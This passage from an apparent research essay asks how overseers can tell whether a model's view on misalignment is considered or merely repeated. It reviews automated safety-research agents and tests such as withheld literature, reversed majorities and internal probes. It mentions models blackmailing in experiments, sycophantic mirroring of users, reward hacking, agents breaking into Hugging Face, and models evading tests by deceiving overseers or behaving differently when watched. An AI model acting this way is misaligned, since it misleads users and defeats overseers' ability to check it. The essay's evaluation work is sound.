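For each failure, four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the survey, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could see one another's results on a leaderboard. To score well, a method had to improve the model on every one of several tests for the failure without clearly reducing its general abilities. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% (for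 sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and most of the methods for each failure used the same kind of training. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues call this pattern a "method monoculture" and say the dominant literature drove the agents' choices.

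Yet the agents did more than repeat that literature. On jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and on concealed uncertainty, they began with one training method and switched when another scored better. A considered view should respond to results in this way, and the agents' choices did, at least among the options they tried. The shared survey and leaderboard would also lead agents towards the same methods even if their own training had given them no common preference.

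The human ideas in the study were not obviously more original than the agents'. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to propose 30 methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each. Claude models then rated how surprising each idea was from 1 to 100. The agents' winning method scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power-seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. For reducing deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both relied mainly on training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. People who have read the same papers also converge on similar ideas. But the scores are only a rough guide, because Claude models judging Claude's ideas may share the agents' sense of what is surprising.

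The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the agents could learn from around 150 attempts per failure while the people could not revise the ideas they submitted. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results.

In another experiment, the team accepted a method only if a judge rated it above 60 for surprise. The winning methods' ratings rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power-seeking, and they did as well as or better than the earlier winners on the scored tests. In separate simulated conversations, the unusual method for power-seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the unusual method for sycophancy was worse than the usual one and barely better than no training. Agents can therefore find uncommon ideas when required to, and some of those ideas are good, but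 one run for each failure is too few to tell how often.

### Whether varied starting points help

Anthropic's two studies differ on whether agents should start in different places. In the earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods, and the best of these scored 0.23. The agents eventually reached 0.97.

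Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents without guidance and gave each agent in another team its own broad research direction. The unguided agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own predictions. The guided agents continued to explore a wider range of approaches, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on jailbreaks, with seven teams in each condition. Teams received no human idea, one idea for all five agents, or a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with more variety, equivalent to about 3.7 equally common families of methods, compared with 2.8 for teams sharing one idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half, all three types of team were down to the equivalent of 1.3 families out of a possible eight. The unguided teams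 finished with the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

The instructions may explain the conflict. Chen's agents started from a detailed proposal and could abandon it if something else worked better, so they could soon converge on the approaches that scored well on the leaderboard. Wen's agents had vague directions and room to develop their own ideas. In Wen and colleagues' preliminary tests, giving agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse. The studies also used different models and problems. The earlier result comes from a single team in each condition, so it could be partly luck.

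In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, sharing results didn't clearly hurt agents' work on sycophancy, though Zollman's model might suggest it would. When the agents couldn't see one another's findings, the best score fell from 23% to 17% of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues treat this drop as only suggestive, because repeated runs of the same set-up varied by more than six percentage points.

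### Why a scoreboard limits the lesson

An agent in these studies could find out within hours whether an unpopular method worked. If it did, it rose up the leaderboard and other agents could adopt it, so a minority view needed only one agent to try it. Someone who doubts that misalignment is role-play has no such leaderboard. That doubt survives only if enough people find the arguments for it worth pursuing. Fewer people may pursue them if everyone consults a model that favours the role-play explanation.

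Scores can also hide a disagreement about what to measure. Chen and colleagues had agents improve a model's resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) using a single test. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test, 2% on a second test and −12% on a third, where it made the model worse. If the field had agreed to use only the first test, it would have measured rapid progress, and a critic who doubted the test would have been right. Wen and colleagues similarly found no reliable improvement when they tried one of their agents' best methods on a much larger Claude model.

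A minority view about which failures matter is at an even greater disadvantage. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no tests, which leaves the agents with nothing to improve. This resembles Hao and colleagues' finding that AI use is concentrated where data is plentiful. If automated research becomes much cheaper than human research, agents could make thousands of attempts to fix a failure with five good tests and none to fix one that only a few people worry about. Writing a test for a neglected failure may then help a minority view more than another essay defending it.

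### Keeping minority views alive

Using several models is the simplest remedy, but it works only if their answers differ. If the 60 adopters in the worked example used three models that all favoured role-play, the split would still be 88/8/4. If one of the three favoured the second explanation and 20 of the adopters used that model, the split would be 68/28/4, and the field's chance of success would return to 85%. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, a laboratory would have to check that its models differ on the question at hand.

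Assigning positions is more reliable. A research manager could ask 26 of the 60 to work on role-play, 22 on the models' own goals and 12 on reward-seeking. With the 40 who never used the model, this would produce the best possible split, 54/30/16. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents can benefit from this kind of direction, but Chen and colleagues' suggests that they won't keep to it if they can see that another approach scores better, so someone has to enforce the assignment for a while. Human researchers may also work half-heartedly on ideas they think are wrong, a problem that agents may not have.

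A model could also deliberately sample rare views. If it gave each of the three answers in proportion to its support, the split would stay at 70/20/10 on average. If it gave each answer equally often, the split would be 48/28/24 and the field's chance would be 86%, slightly better than before anyone used the model. Equal sampling helps here because there are only three positions and the least popular still has a 10% chance of being right. With 50 positions, most of them hopeless, it would waste nearly everyone's time. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, choosing at random among the top tenth of teams instead of always recommending the best one helped only when the AI's decisions were largely separate from the rest.

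Advice tailored to each team worked more widely in that simulation. The AI found the single change that would most improve the team's own strategy. This produced better results in many settings and, at low rates of use, kept as much variety as having no AI, or slightly more. The benefits grew when teams concentrated their own exploration on the decisions the AI couldn't help with. But the simulated AI had complete information about each team's strategy and the exact effect of each change. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that real personalisation could strengthen people's existing biases. A sycophantic model that agreed with every user would preserve the 70/20/10 split only by never giving anyone a good objection to their view.

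Random or assigned answers also mislead anyone who asks the model what is true. A researcher who asks whether misalignment is role-play should get the model's best estimate, not a minority view chosen to balance the field. The model could then separately answer where another researcher would be most useful. In the worked example, it might give role-play a 70% chance of being the right explanation and still advise its next user to work on something else.

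## Tests that could separate a considered view from a repeated one

A model's estimate that role-play has a 70% chance of being the right explanation might reflect the balance of opinion or the model's own reading of the evidence. An overseer can try to find out which by changing either the balance of opinion or the evidence while keeping the other fixed. The overseer can also check whether the estimate affects the model's other answers, or examine the model's internal activity. Researchers have tried versions of most of these tests, but mainly on politics, settled science and chemistry.

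In every test, asking for a probability helps get past any trained-in hedging, and asking several times helps average out random variation.

### Withholding the literature

Developers could test whether a model only repeats what people have written about role-playing by training a copy without that writing. They would show the copy the prompts, transcripts and results of the blackmail experiments, without the researchers' interpretations, and ask what explains them. If the model only repeats what it was trained on, the copy's answer should be vague, shift with the wording of the question, or come from another source, such as science fiction. A copy that can weigh evidence should reach a definite estimate or say what is missing, and its answer should change if someone alters the results.

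Redwood Research suggests several ways to set up such tests. Developers could filter the training data. If that proves too difficult, they could train a new model from scratch on the output of an existing one (distillation), or use only text from before a very early date. Distillation could also leak opinions to the new model, because the existing model was trained on the literature and its output may reflect that.

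Unpublished research avoids much of the filtering. Redwood Research points out that two organisations have unreleased conceptual work: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. Judges could see whether a model reproduces or improves on that work. A match would show that the model can reason like MIRI's researchers, which is worth knowing even if they were wrong.

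An older proposal, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, gives a different reason for removing the alignment literature, arguing that a misaligned model could evade tests more easily if it had read how people design them. It estimates that dropping the two main alignment forums and the machine-learning papers would remove about 80% of the worrying material. One objection is that the filtered model would be a poor research assistant, but the post argues that developers could check it for safety first and train it on alignment research only if it passed.

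The same sequence would make a good test of opinions, since an overseer could ask about role-playing before and after the extra training. But alignment writing contains both arguments and verdicts, so a change of opinion wouldn't show which of them mattered. A third copy could help, trained on the literature with the verdicts edited out:

| Which copies agree about role-play | What probably made the difference |
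|---|---|
| All three | The experiments, or something all three learned elsewhere |
| The arguments-only and full-literature copies, but not the one without the literature | The published arguments |
| The arguments-only copy and the one without the literature, but not the full-literature copy | The published verdicts |

Two copies that guess will agree on a single yes-or-no question half the time, so the comparison needs several questions. On the 15 statements in CaML's second poll, their chance of agreeing on at least 12 would be less than 2%.

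Philosophers have already debated a similar test, which the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed for detecting consciousness in machines. A chatbot that has read about people's inner lives can talk about having one whether or not it does. Schneider and Turner would therefore keep such writing away from an AI during its development, then ask it about ideas such as a mind leaving its body or surviving death. If it grasped them easily, imitation would be a poor explanation.

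David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel replied that the test has an "audience problem". The test is meant for people who doubt that a machine built in a certain way could be conscious, but those people have the same reason to doubt that its answers show consciousness. The problem is milder when testing opinions. Even if a filtered model merely recombined what it had read about psychology experiments, its answer would still meet the definition of a considered view so long as it changed when the evidence did.

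### Leaks, lost knowledge and what rediscovery shows

Keeping a subject out of the training text is difficult. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, the model still identified Franklin D. Roosevelt as president from 1933 to 1937.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested its model for such leaks with questions on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak. But the paper notes that a correct answer about an earlier event could also come from a leaked modern account, which this check wouldn't catch. Leaked opinions would be even harder to detect, because a model might have picked up the role-play explanation from a podcast transcript and still be unable to name a single paper on blackmail.

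*IdeaScientist* (2026), which tests how well AI agents propose research, used a lighter check, giving each of five models the titles of ten papers from after the study's cutoff date and asking what the papers contained. The cutoff applied only to what the agents could search for, and the team cautions that it doesn't prove the models had never seen the later papers. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies a simpler substitute, telling a model in the prompt to answer as if its memory ended in a certain year. This is a weak test of opinions because a model can avoid mentioning posts from after 2024 and still favor the views in them.

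Some existing models could be useful here without any filtering. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, lists other model families with fixed training cutoffs. One of them, ChronoGPT, has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. The blackmail experiments date from 2025, so even the latest version's training text should contain nothing about them, though it may include earlier comparisons between chatbots and actors.

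A model trained on less text also has less knowledge. TypewriterLM, the model in *A Language Model from 1913*, was trained on 54 billion tokens, about a tenth of what Tice and colleagues used for a model of similar size. A filter that removed all writing on machine learning might leave a model without the concept of a reward. If that model then couldn't give a sensible answer about role-playing, we would learn little about a model trained on the unfiltered text.

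Research agents seem to depend on their training text. In *InquiTree* (2026), agents that tried to follow the line of inquiry in published papers did worse on papers from after their knowledge cutoffs. However, the later papers may also have been harder, and some of the cutoff dates are estimates.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, offer a theory of how much a model can discover. It depends on facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Suppose a million documents each state one fact, and 200,000 of the facts appear only once. By a standard statistical rule, there is then about a 20% chance that the next document will state a fact that isn't in any of the million. A well-calibrated model should give roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen, some of them true and some false.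 For a large training set, the share it gives to true ones lies between

*α*(1 − *ρ*)*μ* and *βμ*

where *μ* is the 20%. Each plausible new statement has a chance of between *α* and *β* of being true, and *ρ* is the fraction of the model's probability for unseen statements that it wastes on implausible ones. With *α* at 10%, and *β* and *ρ* both at 50%, the model gives between 1% and 10% of its probability to discoveries. Even among its plausible guesses, it would make between one and nine false ones for every true one.

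To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences containing different numbers of one-off facts, then counted how many later results the models got exactly right. More one-off facts consistently led to more discoveries. Arguments about misalignment differ greatly from chemical formulas, but two lessons probably carry over. A model trained on filtered text may miss an argument because the filter removed the rare facts needed to reach it. An overseer should count a model's failures as well as its successes, since a model that offers ten explanations of the blackmail results, one of them role-play, has rediscovered little.

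The makers of talkie propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even a clear success wouldn't show why an ordinary model, which has read Einstein, accepts the theory. Similarly, a student who can prove a theorem may still have copied the proof. Comparing the three copies gets closer to an answer because it measures how the literature affected the opinion, not just what a model can do without that literature.

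### Reversing the majority

An overseer could keep the arguments fixed and change only the reported level of agreement with the conclusion. For example, a model could read the same four arguments on each side of the role-playing question, followed by a statement that 80% of researchers accept the role-play explanation, or that 80% reject it. A model that repeats prevailing views should side with whichever majority is reported, while one with a considered view should answer mainly on the basis of the arguments.

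It may reasonably depend on the majority a little, however, since experts' agreement can be evidence. Goldman's guru suggests a way to allow for this, which is to vary where the majority came from. In one version, 80 of 100 researchers accepted the explanation after each reanalysed the transcripts. In the other, the same 80 accepted it after reading one popular post. For a model that starts at 50%, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

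| Model | After 80 separate analyses | After 80 people read one post |
|---|---|---|
| Follows any majority | 80% | 80% |
| Weighs the majority as evidence | 75% | 53% |
| Ignores the line | 50% | 50% |

The last row is ambiguous. The model may have judged the arguments for itself, or its training text may have fixed its opinion so firmly that one line about a made-up poll can't change it. A change of opinion in this test is therefore more informative than no change.

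Reversing the majority in the training text would be a stronger test. Developers could write several thousand documents that each set out the same arguments, then train two copies of a model on them. For one copy, 80% of the documents would end by accepting the role-play explanation, and for the other, 80% would reject it. If the copies then held opposite opinions, the documents' verdicts must have caused the difference. If both held about the same opinion, the majority in those documents didn't determine it.

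The overseer should ask each copy both what is true and what most researchers think, because a copy might learn that most researchers hold a view and still disagree with it. A badly worded question would confuse the copy's own view with its belief about the majority view. The documents should also be written carefully, because a model may learn to distrust articles that list four strong objections to a view and then accept it without explanation.

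No published experiment seems to have done this with a disputed research question. *MillStone* tested nine models with neutrally worded questions on 107 contentious American issues from Britannica's ProCon website. The models received no arguments, human-written arguments for one side only, a balanced set, or three arguments for one side and one for the other. The last condition comes close to the prompt version, but the side with three arguments also has more content, so a model that moves towards it may be counting sources or weighing what they say. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the four arguments the same and change only who endorses them.

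### Changing the arguments

The opposite test keeps the majority opinion fixed and changes the evidence. The prompt could give the same poll figures each time, then describe a new experiment in which researchers removed all the dramatic details from the blackmail scenario. In one version of the prompt, the models in the experiment stop blackmailing people, and in the other they continue. A considered view should change with the result, while a repeated one should stay the same.

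A model that simply goes along with whatever it reads would also move in both cases. To catch this, each experiment needs a flawed twin with the same length, tone and conclusion. For example, the twin might also report that the blackmail continued, but with a methods section that shows the team had run the original dramatic prompts by mistake. Suppose a model starts at 70% (these figures are invented too):

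| Model | After the sound experiment against role-play | After its flawed twin |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 70% | 70% |
| Goes along with the text | 45% | 45% |
| Considered view | 45% | 69% |

Only the difference between the two columns shows that the quality of the evidence affects the model's opinion. A model could still fail this test because it is poor at spotting flaws, so the overseer should first check that the model can find the mistake when asked to look for one.

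In *MillStone*, arguments often changed models' opinions. All nine models shifted their stance significantly on many issues, and an authoritative source could sway them easily. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only repeat fixed positions from training. However, many opinions were very firm at the start. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before seeing any arguments. Every model that took the full test had some issues on which even one-sided arguments made no difference. Arguments sometimes backfired, and those against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favourable to a ban.

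*MillStone* used arguments from reputable human sources and didn't test flawed versions of them, so its measure of open-mindedness can't separate good judgment from gullibility. The paper itself describes it as a measure of how easily someone could manipulate a model's opinions. Some of the changes it recorded were from refusing to answer to giving an answer, not from one opinion to another. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer the gun control question 83% of the time when given no arguments, and adding any arguments, even balanced ones, made it much more willing to answer contentious questions.

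In real conversations, the arguments usually come from someone who wants the model to agree. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including euthanasia, pensions, evolution and whether AI can be conscious. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, spent five turns playing a user who supported a claim about the topic, opposed it or was undecided. In some conversations it kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in others it argued about the topic without asking. A third model judged which side the assistant had taken by the final turn.

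The team counted an assistant as mirroring the user if it ended up agreeing with the claim when the user was for it and rejecting the claim when the user was against it. The median assistant did this on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. (The abstract calls this an increase of two to three times, but the medians differ by a factor of about 1.6.) The assistants varied a great deal:

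| Assistant | Topics mirrored when asked | Topics mirrored in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |

An assistant that mirrors the user isn't necessarily just complying, since someone who hears five rounds of good arguments for euthanasia and none against might reasonably lean that way by the end. But most of these arguments were presumably in the assistants' training text, so repeating them shouldn't have changed much. Some assistants also gave way on vaccines, climate change and evolution, where no fair weighing of the evidence could support both sides. Haiku's low figure needs careful reading, because the test has a separate category for assistants that contradict the user each time, and their answers depend on the user's view as much as those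 of assistants that always agree.

Nogueira and colleagues cite two earlier studies with contrasting results. Kaur (2025) found that models mirrored users more when the users' arguments were stronger, which suggests that the reasons had some effect. Kim and Khashabi (2025) found that models changed their verdict when a user pushed back, even though they had judged the same two arguments correctly side by side. That looks more like compliance than poor judgment, and it suggests an overseer will assess a model's judgment more accurately by presenting both sides at once.

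In the persuasion study, users with an opinion always argued for their own side, so it couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the user's opinion. A simple way to separate them would be for the user to say that misalignment is mostly role-play but paste in the best case against that view, and then do the reverse. A model that responds to reasons should follow the pasted arguments, while a sycophantic one should agree with the user's stated view.

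Most of the study's authors work for Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that made two of the assistants. The results show little sign of favouritism, since the company's larger model, Sabiá-4, mirrored the user on 92% of topics in debate.

### Following the opinion into other questions

A person who really believes that misalignment is mostly role-play will expect certain results from certain experiments and spend a research budget accordingly. Some alignment researchers call the same property in a model "belief propagation", meaning that if the model can use information in one context, it should use it in every other context where it matters.

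Probabilities make this easy to check. Suppose a model gives role-play a 70% chance of being the right explanation. It predicts that once researchers remove the drama, models would blackmail someone in 10% of runs if that explanation is right and in 60% if not. Its overall forecast should then be 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%. If the model forecasts 55% while helping plan that experiment in a separate conversation, it is behaving as if role-play had only a 10% chance. The forecast should also change when the opinion does. If a sound experiment lowers the model's estimate for role-play from 70% to 45%, the forecast should rise from 25% to 37.5%.

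A model that merely repeats its training text can pass this check if the linked opinions also come from that text. Field found that experts' beliefs about AI risk fall into two clusters, so a model could learn a whole cluster and appear consistent. The linked questions should therefore be ones nobody has written about, such as how an experiment the overseer has just designed will turn out.

Even then, passing shows only that the opinion is well connected to the rest of what the model knows, as Slocum and colleagues' implanted falsehoods often were. Failing is more informative, because if a model's stated view of role-playing doesn't affect its forecasts or its choice of experiments, the view may be little more than a sentence it has learned to produce.

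The persuasion study gives some idea of how often a stated opinion differs from the one that shapes a conversation. Nogueira and colleagues compared each assistant's classification when asked for its opinion with its classification in debate. The two differed on 24% to 74% of topics, depending on the assistant. A low figure isn't always a good sign, since Mistral Large 3 had the lowest only because it mirrored the user on most topics both times. Totals can also mislead. Kimi K2's classification changed on 20 of the 38 topics, so the positions it held in debate were often not the ones it gave when asked. The team concludes that its opinions survive debate because it held a position of its own on 55% of topics when asked and on 60% in debate.

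To go beyond consistency, Redwood Research suggests asking a model that has never trained on forecasting to predict data that the overseer has held back, since people can check a forecast even when they can't check the judgment behind it. For role-playing, the overseer could ask the model to predict the results of 20 new versions of the blackmail test and then run them. This would show whether the model's overall opinion helps it predict anything, though nobody can yet say whether that opinion is right. It would also give the model a track record, which an overseer needs to judge how much weight to give its occasional dissent.

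### Looking inside the model

A model that keeps its opinion after reading contrary evidence may have weighed the evidence and found it weak, or may never have taken it in. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) looked for this difference in how models respond to people who doubt established science. The study collected 135,000 answers on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution from three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The user's comments ranged from neutral to strongly sceptical, while the question stayed the same.

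Cheon expected the models to move towards a false balance between the science and the doubts, but none did in single exchanges. On climate change, strong scepticism nearly tripled the rate at which Llama used phrases asserting the scientific consensus, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rate rose by about half as much, and Mistral's hardly changed.

Judging by behaviour alone, Mistral looks the steadiest of the three models. To see why, Cheon trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether the user had been neutral or strongly sceptical. The best probe was right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed robust because its internal activity barely reflected the scepticism, and calls this accidental robustness.

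The evidence for that conclusion is only suggestive. Judging by the confidence intervals, each probe had only about 50 test cases. A probe can also miss information that a model has. Mistral became more assertive after five turns of growing scepticism, so it must have registered something. The contrast with the other models isn't clear-cut either. Cheon presents Qwen as the model whose robustness might be expected to last, but Qwen gave way the most over the same five turns. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened under scepticism, while its rebuttals of climate myths grew stronger.

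A probe can show what a model represents, but not whether the model uses that information. Cheon tested this in Llama with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. Copying activity from the neutral conversation into the sceptical one restored the neutral behaviour in half of the cases, and in 83% of those where the two conversations had produced different behaviour. The result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39), and Cheon treats it as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it.

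The study is about users' doubt, which isn't evidence, so a model with a considered view of climate change shouldn't become much more or less sure of it because a user sounds sceptical. Llama's stronger assertions on climate were therefore a reaction to the user, even though its position was correct. If a model defends the role-play explanation more forcefully after a challenge, an overseer shouldn't take this as a sign that the model has good reasons.

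The same methods could test opinions more directly. A model would read two reports of the undramatic blackmail experiment that differed only in the result. If a probe couldn't detect from the model's internal activity which result the model had read, researchers would learn very little from an unchanged opinion. If it could, they would copy the activity that represents the result from one run into the other and see whether the opinion changed. They would then do the same with the line about what most researchers think. Copying the result should change a considered view more than copying the majority opinion does, while an echo should change only when the majority opinion is copied.

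These experiments need access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. Nobody knows whether Cheon's findings hold for models of that size. If the training text is also available, attribution could show whether the documents that influenced an answer mostly contain verdicts or methods.

### Combining the tests

The cheap tests should come first, since a clear failure may make the expensive ones unnecessary. An overseer could proceed like this:

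1. Choose a set of disputed statements and write down in advance what each result would mean. Ask the model for its probabilities many times to find out how much they vary by chance.
2. Try the tests on a model known to be an echo. Developers could make one by training a copy on thousands of documents that assert a verdict on role-playing. If the tests don't expose it, they need improving.
3. In prompts, vary the majority, the quality of the evidence and the user's own view separately.
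4. Ask for forecasts of experiments that nobody has run, compare them with the stated opinion, and run the experiments.
5. If the opinion hasn't moved, use probes and patching to find out whether the model took in the evidence.
6. If a major decision depends on the answer, train copies with the majority reversed or the literature withheld.

The second step matters because an echo can pass some of these tests easily, as Slocum and colleagues' implanted beliefs did.

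| Result | Counts against |
|---|---|
| The estimate follows a majority that only copied one post | A considered view |
| Sound and flawed experiments move the estimate equally | A considered view |
| The estimate stays put after a sound objection | A considered view |
| The forecasts don't fit the stated probability | A considered view |
| Sound experiments move the estimate and flawed ones don't, with the majority fixed | An echo |
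| Copies trained on opposite majorities reach the same opinion | An echo |
| The forecasts do better on new experiments than the published opinions would | An echo |
| Adding published verdicts to the arguments doesn't change the opinion | An echo |

Poor forecasts wouldn't prove that a model was repeating other people's views, because a considered view can be wrong. A model that changes its opinion equally in response to sound and flawed experiments is more likely to be agreeing with whatever it was last shown than repeating the literature.

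No single result settles whether an opinion is considered or repeated, and several together may be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that an opinion is considered, and then sees three results that are each three times as likely from a considered view as from a repeated one. If the tests are independent, the chance rises to 87%. If all three depend on the same thing, such as the model recognising what kind of answer the tester is looking for, they count as only one result and the chance rises to 43%.

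Training can also spoil the tests, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may only teach it to pass. Redwood Research recommends improving a model against one set of tests and then checking it on another set that differs enough to reveal the problem. It also warns that many of these tests rely on people judging the model's output, so a model could do well by matching human judgment, including its errors. The flawed twins help with this because the overseer inserted the flaw and knows the right response. Behavioural tests work only if the model isn't deliberately deceiving its overseers or acting differently because it has noticed it is being tested.

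The results may well differ between questions. A model might revise its estimate sensibly when the blackmail experiments turn out differently, but repeat the majority view of why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The overseer could then treat the first opinion as independent evidence and the second as a summary of what people have written.
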